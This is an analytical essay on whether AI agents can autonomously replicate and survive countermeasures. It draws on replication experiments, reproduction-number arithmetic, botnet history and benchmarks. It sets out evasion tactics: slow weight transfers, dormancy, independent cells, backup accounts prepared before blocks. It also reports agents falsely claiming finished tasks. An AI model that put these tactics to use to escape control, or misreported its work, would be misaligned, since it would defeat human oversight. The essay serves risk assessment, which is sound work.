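The retry argument removes the restriction to one attempt per task. A system that could send each stage to several models, and recognise which one succeeded, might get part of the composite's advantage without knowing in advance which model to choose. The gain would be large but limited. Going from 2 hours 42 minutes to 10 hours equals about seven months of progress at the doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues estimate. The composite is also weak evidence about repeated tries by a single model, because most of its advantage could come from different agents being good at different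 things.

For the other check, METR ran the model in OpenAI's Codex harness and in a simple one that condensed the agent's record whenever it grew too long. The model appeared to do worse in both than in METR's usual harness, and its time horizon with Codex was under an hour. However, the task sets weren't identical, METR had spent much less time refining the condensing harness, and it suspected that Codex suited a different style of work.

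The commercial products compared better in a later test, but still showed no advantage. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Anthropic's Claude Code and in a bare loop of acting and reading the result. GPT-5 did slightly worse in Codex than in Triframe, a METR harness that generates several possible actions and has other copies of the model rate them, but the difference was within the noise. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) barely changed the horizon. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had likewise gained only modestly from tokens beyond the first 5 million of its 32 million.

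So a to-do list, a condensed record and more time do not enable an agent that can handle three-hour tasks to handle forty-hour ones. This counts against the idea that any reasonable harness will supply the continuity an agent lacks. It doesn't refute the formula, because none of these harnesses had an outside check on each stage that could return the agent to a known good state. An agent that wrongly believes it has finished will stop, however much of its budget remains.

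Harnesses built for a particular job can make much more difference. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models on various agent benchmarks, mostly comparing a general harness with one designed for the benchmark. The specialised harness usually raised accuracy, and in the best cases it gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. But some models did worse with it, and the designers may have fitted their harnesses too closely to the benchmarks. A harness for replication would be specialised, so METR's null results for general-purpose products may understate what it could do.

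### Who splits up the work

In all three puzzle studies, people supplied the plan. A replicating agent would also need a plan, and working out a good one may be the part that requires a long task horizon. A person who writes a ten-stage list for an agent has already worked out which machine is suitable, what order the stages must go in, and how to tell when each one is done.

Some harnesses, though written by people, let the model decide how to divide a task. *OneDayAgent* (2026) describes one in which a planner turns a long request into an ordered list of subtasks. Each subtask receives the results of earlier ones, but not the full record of how they were done.

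Splitting a task between agents works when a short note can contain everything the next agent needs to know. The 2023 agent that researched the wrong student failed because its note left out the university. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. One agent explores the rooms and reports where the target object is, such as an egg on a countertop, and another agent fetches it. The second agent needs to know little more than the object and its location. A note between the stages of copying could be almost as short: the machine's address, how to log in, where the files are, and which stages are done.

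A model that makes its own plan can also stick to it after the plan turns out to be bad. In one of METR's runs, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that the resulting solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Checks on the individual steps wouldn't have helped, because the plan was at fault. In another task, which allowed only a limited number of queries, the model used most of them in a script that didn't print the answers. An agent with a fixed server budget could waste it just as easily.

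Who divided the task into stages matters a lot when judging what a model can do. If a person wrote the stages, success shows that the model can follow them, but doesn't show whether it could have found them itself. This matters less when judging the danger, because someone has to do the work only once and can then put the stages, checks and retry rules into the harness included with every copy.

Copies that share a list also tend to fail together. If a hosting company changes its sign-up process, every copy will have the same outdated instructions and will fail when it retries them.

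## The case that a population can grow although most copies fail

Retries help a single agent complete the whole chain. A population of copies can grow even if no copy is reliable or lasts long, as long as each copy more than replaces itself on average. Conficker, a computer worm that appeared in 2008, spread around the world without any ability to plan.

### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe a disease by its reproduction number, the average number of people each sick person infects. For AI copies, the number can be written as

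R = a × s × L

Here a is how many attempts a copy makes per day, s is the chance that an attempt produces a working copy, and L is the average lifetime of a copy in days. The population tends to grow if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

Suppose a copy makes one attempt an hour, succeeds 6% of the time and lasts a day on average. R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, is then 24 × 0.06 = 1.44. Although 94% of attempts fail, the population doubles roughly every 38 hours. If defenders halve the average lifetime, R falls to 0.72 and the population dies out. R is 1, the break-even point, when the average lifetime is a little under 17 hours.

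The first two figures are close to laboratory results. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had agents break into deliberately vulnerable servers and set up working copies there. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and 6% of runs succeeded when the agents themselves had to launch the next attack. Nobody has measured how long copies last. If they lasted ten days, which the paper cites as the median time companies take to detect an intruder, R would be 14.4.

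Even the 6% is uncertain. For the larger of the two models, it comes from two successes in 32 runs, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 20%. If each copy makes one attempt an hour and lives for a day, R could be anything from 0.4 to 4.8, so the experiment can't show whether such a population would grow or shrink.

The task horizon still matters because it affects s, but a population can grow even when s is very low. At 24 attempts a day and a one-day life, a copy replaces itself on average if 4.2% of its attempts succeed. If the failure rate is constant, an agent succeeds that often on jobs 4.6 times as long as its horizon. If success instead follows METR's logistic curve, with the slope for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the jobs can be 45 times as long. An agent with a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes could therefore sustain a population if replication would take a skilled person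 up to about 12 hours under the first assumption, or 120 under the second, provided the agent could still make an attempt every hour.

That range assumes that every stage is within the model's reach. If one isn't, s is zero for every copy and so is R.

### Why most lines die out anyway

An R of 1.44 doesn't guarantee growth, because the first copy may lose its machine before it makes another. The simplest way to calculate this risk is a birth-death model, in which every copy has constant hourly chances of making a new copy and of being lost. With R at 1.44, a lone copy has a 59% chance of making a new one before it is lost.

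Let q be the chance that a line started by one copy eventually dies out. Either the founder is lost first, or it makes a copy and then both of their lines have to die out:

q = 1/(1 + R) + (R/(1 + R)) · q²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 1/R. When R is above 1, the probability that a line dies out is the smaller solution, 1/R. For R = 1.44, about 69% of lines therefore die out even though conditions favour growth.

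The chance that every line dies out falls quickly as the number of starting copies rises. At an R of 1.44, it is 2.6% for ten founders that survive or fail independently. A few failed outbreaks would be poor evidence that copies can't spread, because two lines in a row would die out nearly half the time at that R.

The 69% chance of extinction depends partly on how lifetimes vary. In the birth-death model, many copies disappear within hours and a few last for several days. If every copy lasted exactly one day, the chance of extinction would be about 44%. Even an R below 1 can cause trouble, because at 0.72 one founder leads to an average of 3.6 copies, counting itself, before the line ends.

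The model also treats losses as independent, which favours the population argument. Real copies may all use the same hosting company or have the same software flaw, and defenders could then remove them all with one action. Removing nearly all of them isn't enough, however, because at a doubling time of 38 hours, a large population takes only ten and a half days to recover from losing 99% of its copies.

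### Selection in place of planning

Suppose that some hosting companies check new customers carefully and others hardly at all. An agent with a long task horizon might research the companies and choose one that it predicts won't cause trouble. A population can reach much the same result without any copy doing this. Copies try different companies, those that happen to pick a lax one last longer, and their successors inherit the choice.

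A paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry and colleagues develops this idea. It separates two cases, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. In the "breeder" case, developers decide which variants to keep. In the "ecosystem" case, variants that spread, persist or evade constraints become more common because those traits help them reproduce, even if nobody wanted the traits.

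Systems such as EvoPrompt already breed better instructions for a language model by varying them and keeping the best. But these systems use a developer's benchmark to score each variant, and the developer can run as many rounds as the budget allows. In a wild population, selection depends only on how many successors each copy leaves.

Suppose that in the population with an R of 1.44, one copy in a hundred has a method that doubles its success rate to 12%. If that copy's line survives, its descendants make up half of the population after about three days. The line has a 35% chance of dying out first.

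The speed depends on each attempt being quick. Anthropic's October 2026 study of cheap home devices found that a small model needed 28 to 51 hours just to get a model running on a new device, according to volny.centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*. At 40 hours per attempt, copies would have to last 40 days on average to keep R at 1.44, and the better method would take about four months to reach half of the population, during which defenders could change a great deal.

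Selection also needs differences that copies pass on. Copied weights are identical, and retraining them on a stolen machine would be slow, so most inherited variation would be in the prompt, the notes and the harness. In the longest chain that Air and colleagues ran, each copy passed on the original prompt unchanged. The agents varied in how they moved files and arranged the software, but they made those choices from scratch on each machine, and the prompt contained no record of which choices had worked.

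In the Anthropic study, a small model's success at setting up a copy rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when each generation left notes for the next, volny.centrum.cz reports. This is learning rather than selection, since it would work even if every copy left the same number of successors. Learning is faster than selection because one copy's discovery can help all its descendants at once, but a wrong note spreads the same way.

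A third limit is the number of suitable machines, because a small population produces few variants and loses many of the good ones by chance. Cheap devices are plentiful but have little computing power, even combined. The same study estimated that a very large network of hijacked home devices could hold about 133,000 copies but would have no more total computing power than about 40 data-centre chips.

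Some problems would be hard even for a large, fast-replicating population, because selection can favour only methods that already help. If getting past a new defence requires two changes and neither is useful alone, a planner can deliberately make both, but a population must acquire both by chance. Copies built on language models can partly overcome this limit by deliberately redesigning their successors. But they then need good judgement about what to change, which selection was supposed to make less necessary.

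### Personality self-replicators

Some agents can copy themselves without moving any weights. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, stores each agent's distinct instructions and personality in a few text files totaling about 50 kilobytes. The rest of the software is free to download, and the model usually runs on a company's servers. To replicate, the agent uploads its text files to another server, installs the software and starts it.

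AI safety researchers began discussing such agents in early 2026, under the name "personality self-replicators". RepliBench had already considered copies that rely on a provider's model. The largest copies in the experiments by Air and colleagues had about 119 gigabytes of weights, more than two million times the size of the text files.

This removes several obstacles. Any small server will do, so suitable machines are plentiful. An agent might not need to break in anywhere, because its owner may have given it access to a cloud account. Each copy can also use one of the best models available, rather than one small enough to run on a stolen machine.

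The drawback is that each copy has to buy or steal access from the company that runs the model. If that company learns to recognise the whole family of copies, it can cut off all those using its models on the same day. The agents could switch to another provider fairly easily, since the text files work with any capable model, but in early 2026 few companies offered models good enough to keep an agent going for long. Hosting companies and payment services could also cut copies off.

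Providers may find the agents hard to spot, because providers process tens of trillions of tokens a day and a copy's requests can look like those of any other automated program. Providers also lose control over the agents as cheap or free open-weight models improve. A copy that runs an open-weight model itself is outside the providers' control, but it is then an ordinary weight-copying replicator.

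Much of the long discussion of the proposal was about what such a population would look like. One participant expected the agents to resemble species that have many offspring and invest little in each. An agent with enough money for one long-lived successor could instead split it equally among 100 copies. If a scammer then emptied one copy's wallet, the other 99 would still have their money. The same participant warned against removing only the copies that are easy to find, because the rest could then spread with less competition, as bacteria can after an incomplete course of antibiotics.

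Some people doubted that the agents could get that far. A user who ran OpenClaw for research reported that it constantly asked for permission and took little initiative, and that the frontier models it needed were expensive. Another commenter pointed out that websites' checks for automated visitors still stopped most agents from opening accounts, and expected a population to come to depend on a single way of getting servers, which defenders could then block.

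Participants also disagreed about whether clumsy early replicators would be a good thing. They might use up the easy money that a more capable successor would otherwise use to fund itself, and they would alert the public. But the warning would be convincing only if defenders had really tried to stop the agents. One participant put the chance that such agents would appear by the end of 2026 at 50%, while the researcher who proposed the term put the chance of serious harm that year below 20%.

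For the question of task horizon, the most important doubt is whether copies can earn enough to pay for a frontier model every month. Unlike installing the text files, this is neither a short job nor one that an agent can easily check. A population can survive many copies going bankrupt only if the others earn enough to pay for their own upkeep and for the replacements.

### Palisade's growth simulator

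Palisade Research, the California AI safety group where Air and colleagues work, also built a public simulator of how copies might spread. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the simulator uses the success rates and replication times from the experiments and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. For Claude Opus, it projected 13,000 copies within twelve hours.

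Simple arithmetic gives almost the same number. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs. If every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes, there are sixteen rounds in twelve hours. The population grows by a factor of 1.81 each round, or about 13,000 over all sixteen. This calculation assumes that no copy is lost and that no two copies choose the same machine.

At a 6% success rate, the same sixteen rounds turn one copy into about two and a half. The figure of 13,000 therefore depends almost entirely on the 81% success rate, which is hard to justify for every generation. Opus has no access to its own weights, so in the experiment it installed an open-weight Qwen model, and Qwen would have to carry out the next attack. If Opus keeps succeeding 81% of the time but its Qwen copies succeed only 6% of the time, there would be about 21 Qwen copies after twelve hours. Reaching 13,000 would require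 every copy to call Opus over the internet, and Anthropic could then cut them all off.

The Decoder reports that Palisade's researchers call the projection an upper limit, because the test machines had weak defences and the agents knew which ones to attack. A real agent would have to find machines with an exploitable weakness and enough processor memory and disk space for the weights. Air and colleagues did not test this search, which they think is probably the main bottleneck. If finding each target took a day, a copy with a 6% success rate would have to last about 17 days to replace itself on average, and one with an 81% success rate about 30 hours.

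Targets also run out. If copies choose among suitable machines at random and can't use one that another copy already holds, growth from an initial R of 1.44 stops when copies hold 31% of the machines, even if owners never repair the weakness.

### How conspicuous the copying is

Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity, objected that the weights are too large to move unnoticed, because every new machine would require sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network. In his remarks to *The Guardian*, quoted by Futurism, he also described many of the test environments as "like soft jelly" and expected much poorer results in a company with even moderate monitoring.

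Moving 119 gigabytes of model weights within an hour requires a steady rate of more than 260 megabits per second, which is unusual for most office servers. But a copy that carries its weights needs a machine with powerful processors, and Air and colleagues point out that large model files move between such machines all the time. Some of their agents also downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, as an ordinary developer would. A smaller model also means less data to move. At the same one byte or so per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 27 gigabytes.

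An agent could also send the files slowly. TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic's researchers describe a trade-off between stealth and speed that favours defenders. Sending 119 gigabytes over a week takes only about 1.6 megabits per second, less than an ordinary video stream. But on the third machine in the Palisade chains, agents completed 16 transfers for every six working copies. At that rate, if each transfer took a week and they ran one after another, a copy would need nearly three weeks to replace itself, compared with 17 hours in the original example.

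Noise causes a deeper problem for the population argument, because an attempt can expose the copy that makes it. An investigator who notices a large transfer on the new machine can trace it back to the sender. Suppose that each attempt has a chance d of getting the attacking copy removed, and that nothing else removes it. The copy then makes 1/d attempts on average, so

R = s/d

Whether the population grows does not depend on how many attempts a copy makes per day. If copies succeed on 6% of attempts, the population shrinks when more than 6% of attempts get them caught. At an 81% success rate, it could still grow if copies were caught on four attempts out of five. Failures are harmless to the population only while they go unnoticed, and a copy with a 6% success rate fails about sixteen times for each success.

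## The case that surviving countermeasures needs long coherent agency

Besides its 20-hour bound, METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gave a reason for doubt that has little to do with task length. METR expected an agent in "adversarial real-world conditions" to need "significant robustness and reliability at much more complex operations".

The fourth argument builds on this remark. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) divides autonomous replication into exfiltration (getting a model's weights out of its developer's systems) and adaptation, and the argument is about adaptation. Under this argument, agents may copy themselves in short, retried steps, and a population may even grow while most attempts fail, but neither will work for long against people who study the copies and change their defences in response. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025)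 says that autonomous replication requires a task horizon measured in weeks and credits METR with the estimate, although METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max says only that 20 hours is too short.

### How an opponent undermines retries

An agent can complete a project by retrying failed stages if it can check each stage, undo failed attempts, make independent attempts and keep finished work. An opponent can interfere with all of these.

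Checking becomes unreliable because defenders often give no sign that they have detected a copy. An investigator who spots one may watch it for a while to learn which other machines it contacts. The operators of Conficker, a worm from 2008, had this problem. SRI International, a research institute that analysed the worm, reports that defenders learned of one new version when a decoy machine received it as an update. The operators had sent the new version to defenders and probably saw no sign of failure.

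Late feedback is also hard to learn from. If a copy disappears two weeks after an investigator notices it, the surviving copies can't easily tell which of its hundreds of actions gave it away. A population could test many ways of hiding at once, but the survivors would need contact between machines to find out which copies had disappeared, and investigators look for that kind of contact.

A copy also can't undo its own exposure. If every action affecting an outside system has a 1% chance of revealing the copy to someone who will remove it, the copy has about a 50% chance of still being hidden after 69 such actions and a 5% chance after 300. To have a 90% chance of staying hidden through 300 actions, it would have to reduce the risk per action to about 0.035%. This is the same arithmetic as Ord's constant failure rate, and retries don't help because a single exposed step can end the attempt.

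Correlated failures matter more when someone is looking for a pattern. Suppose defenders have a 20% chance of discovering each of ten copies in a given month. If these risks are independent, the chance that they find all ten is about one in ten million. If all ten share a habit that gives them away, and finding one copy reveals the habit, the chance could be as high as 20%. Copies with the same weights, instructions and harness are likely to share many habits, since the same model will often respond to an obstacle in the same way.

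Finally, defenders can undo finished work. Suppose a copy depends on ten things, such as servers and accounts, and needs a day to replace any of them. If defenders remove each one every 20 days on average, the copy spends about half its time replacing them. If they remove each one every ten days, replacement takes all its time, so the copy can't reproduce even though it succeeds at every short task.

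### Preparing before the block comes

An agent that only reacts to countermeasures may lose the means to react. If a bank freezes a copy's only account, the copy has no money to set up another. It needs a second account, spare server or backup channel before it loses the first. Until then the reserve costs money and does nothing, so no check in the first few weeks can show whether it was worth having. The agent has to predict what its opponent will do, pay for a defence now, and remember weeks later what it prepared and why. This requires coherent agency and is hard to divide among fresh helpers that each know only their own stage.

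In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that agents could not yet do this kind of sustained work. They lost track of their progress on longer tasks and often failed to adapt to unexpected obstacles, and nobody had shown persistence outside certain laboratory settings. The finding about longer tasks is already dated, because at METR's doubling time, horizons on checkable work grew about sixfold between February and November. The finding about adaptation has held up better, since in mid-2026 METR still judged agents markedly weaker at stealth and at modelling adversaries.

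Laboratory tests capture only part of the difficulty. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for example, describes a test in which an automated process periodically shuts down some of an agent's services but doesn't adapt to the agent's behavior. The best evidence on opponents that do adapt comes from older software with human operators.

### Conficker and the people who fought it

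Conficker infected Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier. The worm spread by itself but needed its operators to rewrite it. Nobody had publicly identified those operators when the Rendon Group wrote *Conficker Working Group* (2011), an account based on interviews with 15 of the defenders.

Every day, each infected machine used the same formula to calculate a list of 250 web addresses and tried to fetch new instructions from them. The operators could reach the whole botnet (the network of hijacked machines) by registering just one of these addresses, so defenders had to block all 250 every day. But researchers worked out the formula fairly easily, and because every machine used it, one list covered millions of machines. An informal group of companies, academics and internet registries, which became known as the Conficker Working Group, began registering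 the addresses first.

The operators released five main versions in under five months, several of them in answer to something the defenders had done.

| Version | Appeared | What defenders had done | What the operators changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | Issued a patch, which many owners had not installed | (first version) |
| B | 29 December 2008 | Cut off an outside file that the worm needed | Put the file inside the worm; added new ways to spread and to disable antivirus software |
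| B++ | 16 February 2009 | Announced on 12 February that they were blocking the addresses | Added a way to update without the addresses |
| C | Late February 2009 | Registered the daily list of addresses in advance | Raised the list to 50,000 addresses a day, spread over more than 100 countries' registries; let infected machines update one another directly |
| E | 7 April 2009 | Blocked C's addresses | Used the direct connections to install a spam program and fake antivirus software |

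Timing mattered for version C because the operators could deliver it only through the channels they still had. Some machines received it on 5 March, and more received it after human error left an address unregistered on 10 March and again on 17 March. Nearly a million machines upgraded in total. On 1 April, when C was due to start using its new list, the defenders had blocked the addresses and nothing happened. A week later, the operators sent version E through the direct connections, which had been in place for about a month. If they had waited for the block before building that channel, they would have had much more trouble getting it onto the machines.

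They also seem to have watched their opponents closely. Version B avoided addresses connected with security researchers, and it used an encryption method published only about two months earlier. Some defenders suspected that the 50,000 addresses were a diversion, meant to exhaust them while the important communication went through the direct connections. Some also worried that the author was reading their main mailing list.

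The release dates allow a rough estimate of how long this work took. B++ came four days after the Working Group's announcement and shared 86% of its code with B, so one person could have written it in about 32 working hours. Version C, a major rewrite, came about two weeks after the announcement, which is about 80 working hours for one person. That is three times the longest horizon METR had reported by November 2026. At the current rate of growth, public models would reach 80 hours around May 2027. Both estimates of working time could be far too low, because several people may have written the worm, and they may have started before the announcement.

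The programming was probably also the part most like METR's tasks. An agent in the operators' place would have needed to recognise that the address list was its weak point, guess how many registries the defenders could organise, and send out a backup while it could still reach its machines. METR's horizon is weak evidence of how well an agent would make those decisions.

### What carried on without planners

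After April 2009 the operators released no new version, and by the Rendon Group's account they don't appear to have tried to send further instructions. The Working Group considered this its main success. Its main failure was that it could not clean the infected machines, and a year after the worm first appeared, versions A and B were still on an estimated five to thirteen million computers. Version C, the most sophisticated, did worse, dropping from more than a million visible internet addresses in April 2009 to fewer than 400,000 by December, probably because it could update infected machines but lacked the earlier versions' ways of reaching new ones.

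Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, followed the infection in 62 countries until September 2014. Infections typically peaked around the end of 2010, about twenty months after the worm's last update, when it seems to have run out of vulnerable machines. The number of infected machines then fell by 37% a year in the median country, halving about every eighteen months. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster in the several countries that had set up national centres to help people clean their computers.

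Mozi, a botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices, has lasted in much the same way. In late 2023, either its creators or the Chinese authorities sent out an update meant to shut it down. Roughly two years later, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen (*MoZombie*) still found about 12,500 infected devices a day, close to counts from before the shutdown. They saw no new versions or instructions, and the newest flaw the software exploited dated from 2022.

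The median Mozi infection lasted about ten hours, and the mean was 49 hours. The infected population was stable, which implies a reproduction number of about 1, or roughly one new infection per infected device every two days. Some of these new infections would have been the same device catching Mozi again after a restart. The network also depended on a few unusually long-lived infected devices. 83 devices stayed active throughout the measurements, and 71% of the others had at least one of them in their contact lists.

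The two botnets show that a population can persist for years without anyone planning for it. Conficker needed planners to get around the defenders' blocks and keep control of infected machines, but it could spread and survive without planners as long as new or neglected machines remained vulnerable. This supports the population argument, at least for ordinary malware.

This kind of survival would be harder for AI copies that carry their own weights. Conficker used little computing power or bandwidth, partly to avoid notice, and ran on ordinary computers whose owners often did not know anything was wrong. A capable language model puts a heavy load on its host whenever it works. Asghari and colleagues also suggest that some internet providers ignored Conficker because defenders had already made it harmless. People would have much more reason to remove agents that were stealing money or breaking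 into more machines.

Other differences favour the AI agents. Once defenders had cut Conficker off from its operators, machines running version A or B had no way to improve. An AI copy carries its own planner, even if a weak one, and can change its methods without outside instructions. Cutting off communication, the defenders' most successful tactic, would therefore work less well against agents that run their own weights, although it would still work against copies that depend on a company's model.

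### Slow defenders and quick reactions

Defenders can't counter a worm until they act, and that can take months. In January 2009, about 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch for the flaw that Conficker exploited, more than two months after Microsoft issued it. The Conficker Working Group took about as long to form after the worm appeared, and many of its members worked on it at night and on weekends alongside other jobs.

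Defenders can also run out of money. In late 2008, authorities took down the servers that controlled Srizbi, a large spam botnet. The security company FireEye then registered the addresses that the infected machines would try next. It did this for about two weeks, until lack of funding made it hard to continue, and the operators regained control. They had prepared a fallback in advance, but after the takedown they mostly needed to wait. The Conficker defenders had more support, since the body that coordinates internet addresses waived its fees. Even so, some national registries later said they would stop blocking version C's addresses.

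Adapting to a block can be a short task too. When researchers cut off the outside file that Conficker A used, the operators only had to put a copy inside the worm. If a hosting company closes an AI agent's account, the agent detects the problem immediately, and looking for another company might take a few hours.

Defenders can make their actions harder for the copies to interpret by watching silently, but the copies keep spreading in the meantime. A population that doubles every 38 hours, as in the earlier example, would grow more than four hundredfold in two weeks if defenders removed nothing. Removing each copy on sight would give the survivors much quicker feedback about what had failed. Prolonged silent monitoring is therefore likely only when copies spread slowly or defenders are confident that they can remove them all at once.

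A copy might also hide and wait. Staying dormant takes no planning, since a dormant copy is only a set of files. This can preserve a few copies through a crackdown, but dormant copies don't reproduce or earn anything, so they can't sustain a population that has to pay for compute. Something also has to decide when to start them again. A timer could do that without any intelligence, but it couldn't tell whether defenders were still watching.

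### The 2024 debate

Well before agents could replicate, AI safety researchers argued about how much defenders would matter. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, complained that people were neglecting the danger and called for a nonproliferation treaty. He thought that once a leaked or open-weight model could earn enough to sustain itself, reproduce and adapt to avoid detection, it would probably be too late to remove it, because a single surviving copy could start the spread again. He expected the first replicators to be much less capable and thought people could probably stop them if they disrupted society too much, though he was unsure how well society would respond.

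A critic replied that replicating agents would live at the fringes of society, constantly evading people's attempts to find them. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies while using far less computing power, and fooling the police would become harder as they grew. The critic was more worried about people deliberately giving sensitive work to models of roughly human ability. The critic added that researchers had introduced self-replication mainly as something convenient to measure, and that others had since mistaken it for a leading threat.

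Much of the disagreement was about how hard people would look for autonomous AIs. One participant gave around a 60% chance that humanity would hunt them all down, and thought the arguments didn't justify going above 70%. Another agreed that it would be hard to stop the agents from making money through crime, but thought it would be fairly easy to stop them from paying for computing power. But someone reported renting three powerful AI servers the week before without any identity check.

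One participant objected on economic grounds, expecting companies to run similar agents legally. Competition between those companies would push the price of AI services down towards the cost of the computing power, so a rogue agent selling the same services would make no profit, and it would also have to pay to stay hidden. The objection doesn't apply to agents that steal their money or machines, but theft leaves more evidence for investigators to follow.

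METR's own threat model for rogue replication, published later in 2024, was closer to Segerie's view. METR found no decisive barrier to large populations of rogue agents and concluded that authorities would have trouble shutting down clusters of hidden machines. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, likewise warns that shutting down a catastrophically dangerous model with these abilities could be extraordinarily difficult. He cites a RAND report on measures as extreme as disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or trying to shut down the global internet, and doubts that even these would be enough. Air and colleagues also write that a replicating population has "no single off switch". But Barnett notes that some agents able to replicate and adapt might spread widely without being capable of large-scale harm.

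These warnings are compatible with METR's later judgement that OpenAI's models were unlikely to manage rogue replication. The threat model was about whether anything would stop sufficiently capable agents, whereas the later reports were about whether particular models were capable enough. How capable they would need to be depends largely on how the population organises itself. In the forum debate, someone arguing that the threat was real suggested that agents could work in dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security and methods, as insurgent groups and hacker networks do. That would keep the copies from all failing together. But each cell would need to work out methods that differed from the others' and keep them up for months without help. Copies that all follow one inherited recipe can't do that, so the arrangement that is hardest to shut down also requires the most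 independent planning from each cell.

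## Where replication attempts fail: single stages or the whole chain

An agent may fail to replicate because it can't do one stage, or because it can do every stage but rarely completes them all in a row. In the first case, the agent needs a better method for that stage, which a longer task horizon may not provide. The horizon argument predicts the second kind of failure, although retries might still get the agent through. Researchers have tried to tell the two apart by testing stages separately, and by running the whole chain and recording where each attempt stopped.

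### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, took the first approach. It started from the goal of replicating across the internet and divided it into smaller and smaller requirements until it could test each one. The result, described in AISI's *RepliBench* (2025), is a suite of 20 task families in four domains. (AISI gives the number of individual tasks as 86 in one place and 65 in another.)

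| Domain | Example of a task | How models did in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Get a model's weights out past security measures | Struggled against the more realistic defences |
| Obtaining resources | Open an account with a cloud company | Good at using providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency; some success at persuading simulated people to give them money; failed every identity check |
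| Replicating onto compute | Deploy copies across a network that can do the same in turn | Weak |
| Persistence | Build a system for coordinating many machines | Weak, especially at setting up lasting deployments from scratch |

AISI tested seven leading models. The best scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 when it faced only the hardest versions. The scoring allows ten attempts at each task and counts the task as passed if any attempt succeeds, so a model that succeeds on only 6.7% of its attempts has an even chance of passing. If replication required four stages at that level, an agent with ten tries at each stage would finish 6% of the time, and an agent with one try at each would finish about once in 50,000 runs.

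Some failures weren't clearly due to a lack of ability. AISI saw models report finishing a task when they had done nothing, stop early against instructions, and refuse to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated. Runs like these make a model look less capable than it is.

AISI concludes from the scores that a model that can't perform all the component tasks probably can't replicate, but that a model that passes them all might still be unable to combine them. The first conclusion holds only if the agent has no way around the task it fails. In 2025, AISI named identity checks and realistic defences around weights as two of the main obstacles. But an agent that breaks into a machine doesn't have to pass an identity check, and an agent that copies an open-weight model doesn't have to steal weights. Palisade's agents did both a year later.

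Air and colleagues note that AISI's measure of replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, and AISI saw no model try to replicate spontaneously. A model can average 60% and still fail some tasks every time, so it is hard to translate that score into a chance of completing the whole chain.

### Estimating the whole from its parts

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini models on tasks related to self-proliferation, which includes replication and obtaining money and computing power. They tried to calculate an agent's chance of completing a whole task from its success at the parts. In a hundred runs of a whole task, an agent that succeeds once in 15,000 attempts looks the same as one that can never succeed.

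The researchers therefore divided the tasks into milestones. When the agent failed one, they completed it themselves and let the agent try the next. They multiplied the milestones' success rates to estimate the success rate for the whole task. If an agent has a 20% chance at each of six milestones, for example, its chance of completing the task is about 1 in 15,600, but a few dozen tries at each milestone are enough to measure the 20% rates.

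*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark et al., 2024) compared such estimates with agents' true success rates. Estimates based on milestones varied less than those from counting successes, but they were too low for many realistic tasks because the method assumes that agents follow a set list of milestones, and agents may find another route.

In one set of 114 runs in Palisade's data, for example, only 90 agents logged in to the target in the expected way, yet 107 reached the next milestone, full control of the machine. At least 17 had therefore skipped the login. Assuming that every agent had to log in first would give at most a 79% chance of full control, but the actual rate was 94%.

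Testing stages separately can also overestimate an agent's ability. An agent that starts each milestone from a correct position doesn't have to cope with its own earlier work, such as a half-finished installation or a context full of old error messages. (The context is the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once.) Coping with earlier work may be the most important difficulty in a long task.

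### Palisade's experiment, stage by stage

Air and colleagues, whose overall success rates supplied the figures for the growth calculations, also recorded how far each run got.

With open-weight models, Air and colleagues split the work between two agents so that the second could begin with an empty context. The first took control of the target server, then launched the second in the background and gave it the login details and a description of what to copy.

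Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters, refused the task in 77 of 124 runs. The table shows what happened in the other 47. The last column gives the calculated probability of the model passing each stage within three independent tries.

| Stage | Runs that passed | Success rate | With three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the target | 45 of 47 | 96% | over 99.9% |
| Obtain login details | 34 of 45 | 76% | 98.5% |
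| Log in | 31 of 34 | 91% | 99.9% |
| Take full control | 30 of 31 | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Start the second agent | 15 of 30 | 50% | 87.5% |
| Find the model's files | 12 of 15 | 80% | 99.2% |
| Copy the weights | 9 of 12 | 75% | 98.4% |
| Start the model | 9 of 9 | 100% | 100% |
| Get a response from the copy | 9 of 9 | 100% | 100% |
| Whole chain | 9 of 47 | 19% | 84% |

The largest drop in runs came at the handoff, where half of those that had control of the target never got a second agent running. For this model, splitting the work added this handoff failure, though it was meant to prevent a different kind. Every run that copied the weights produced a working copy.

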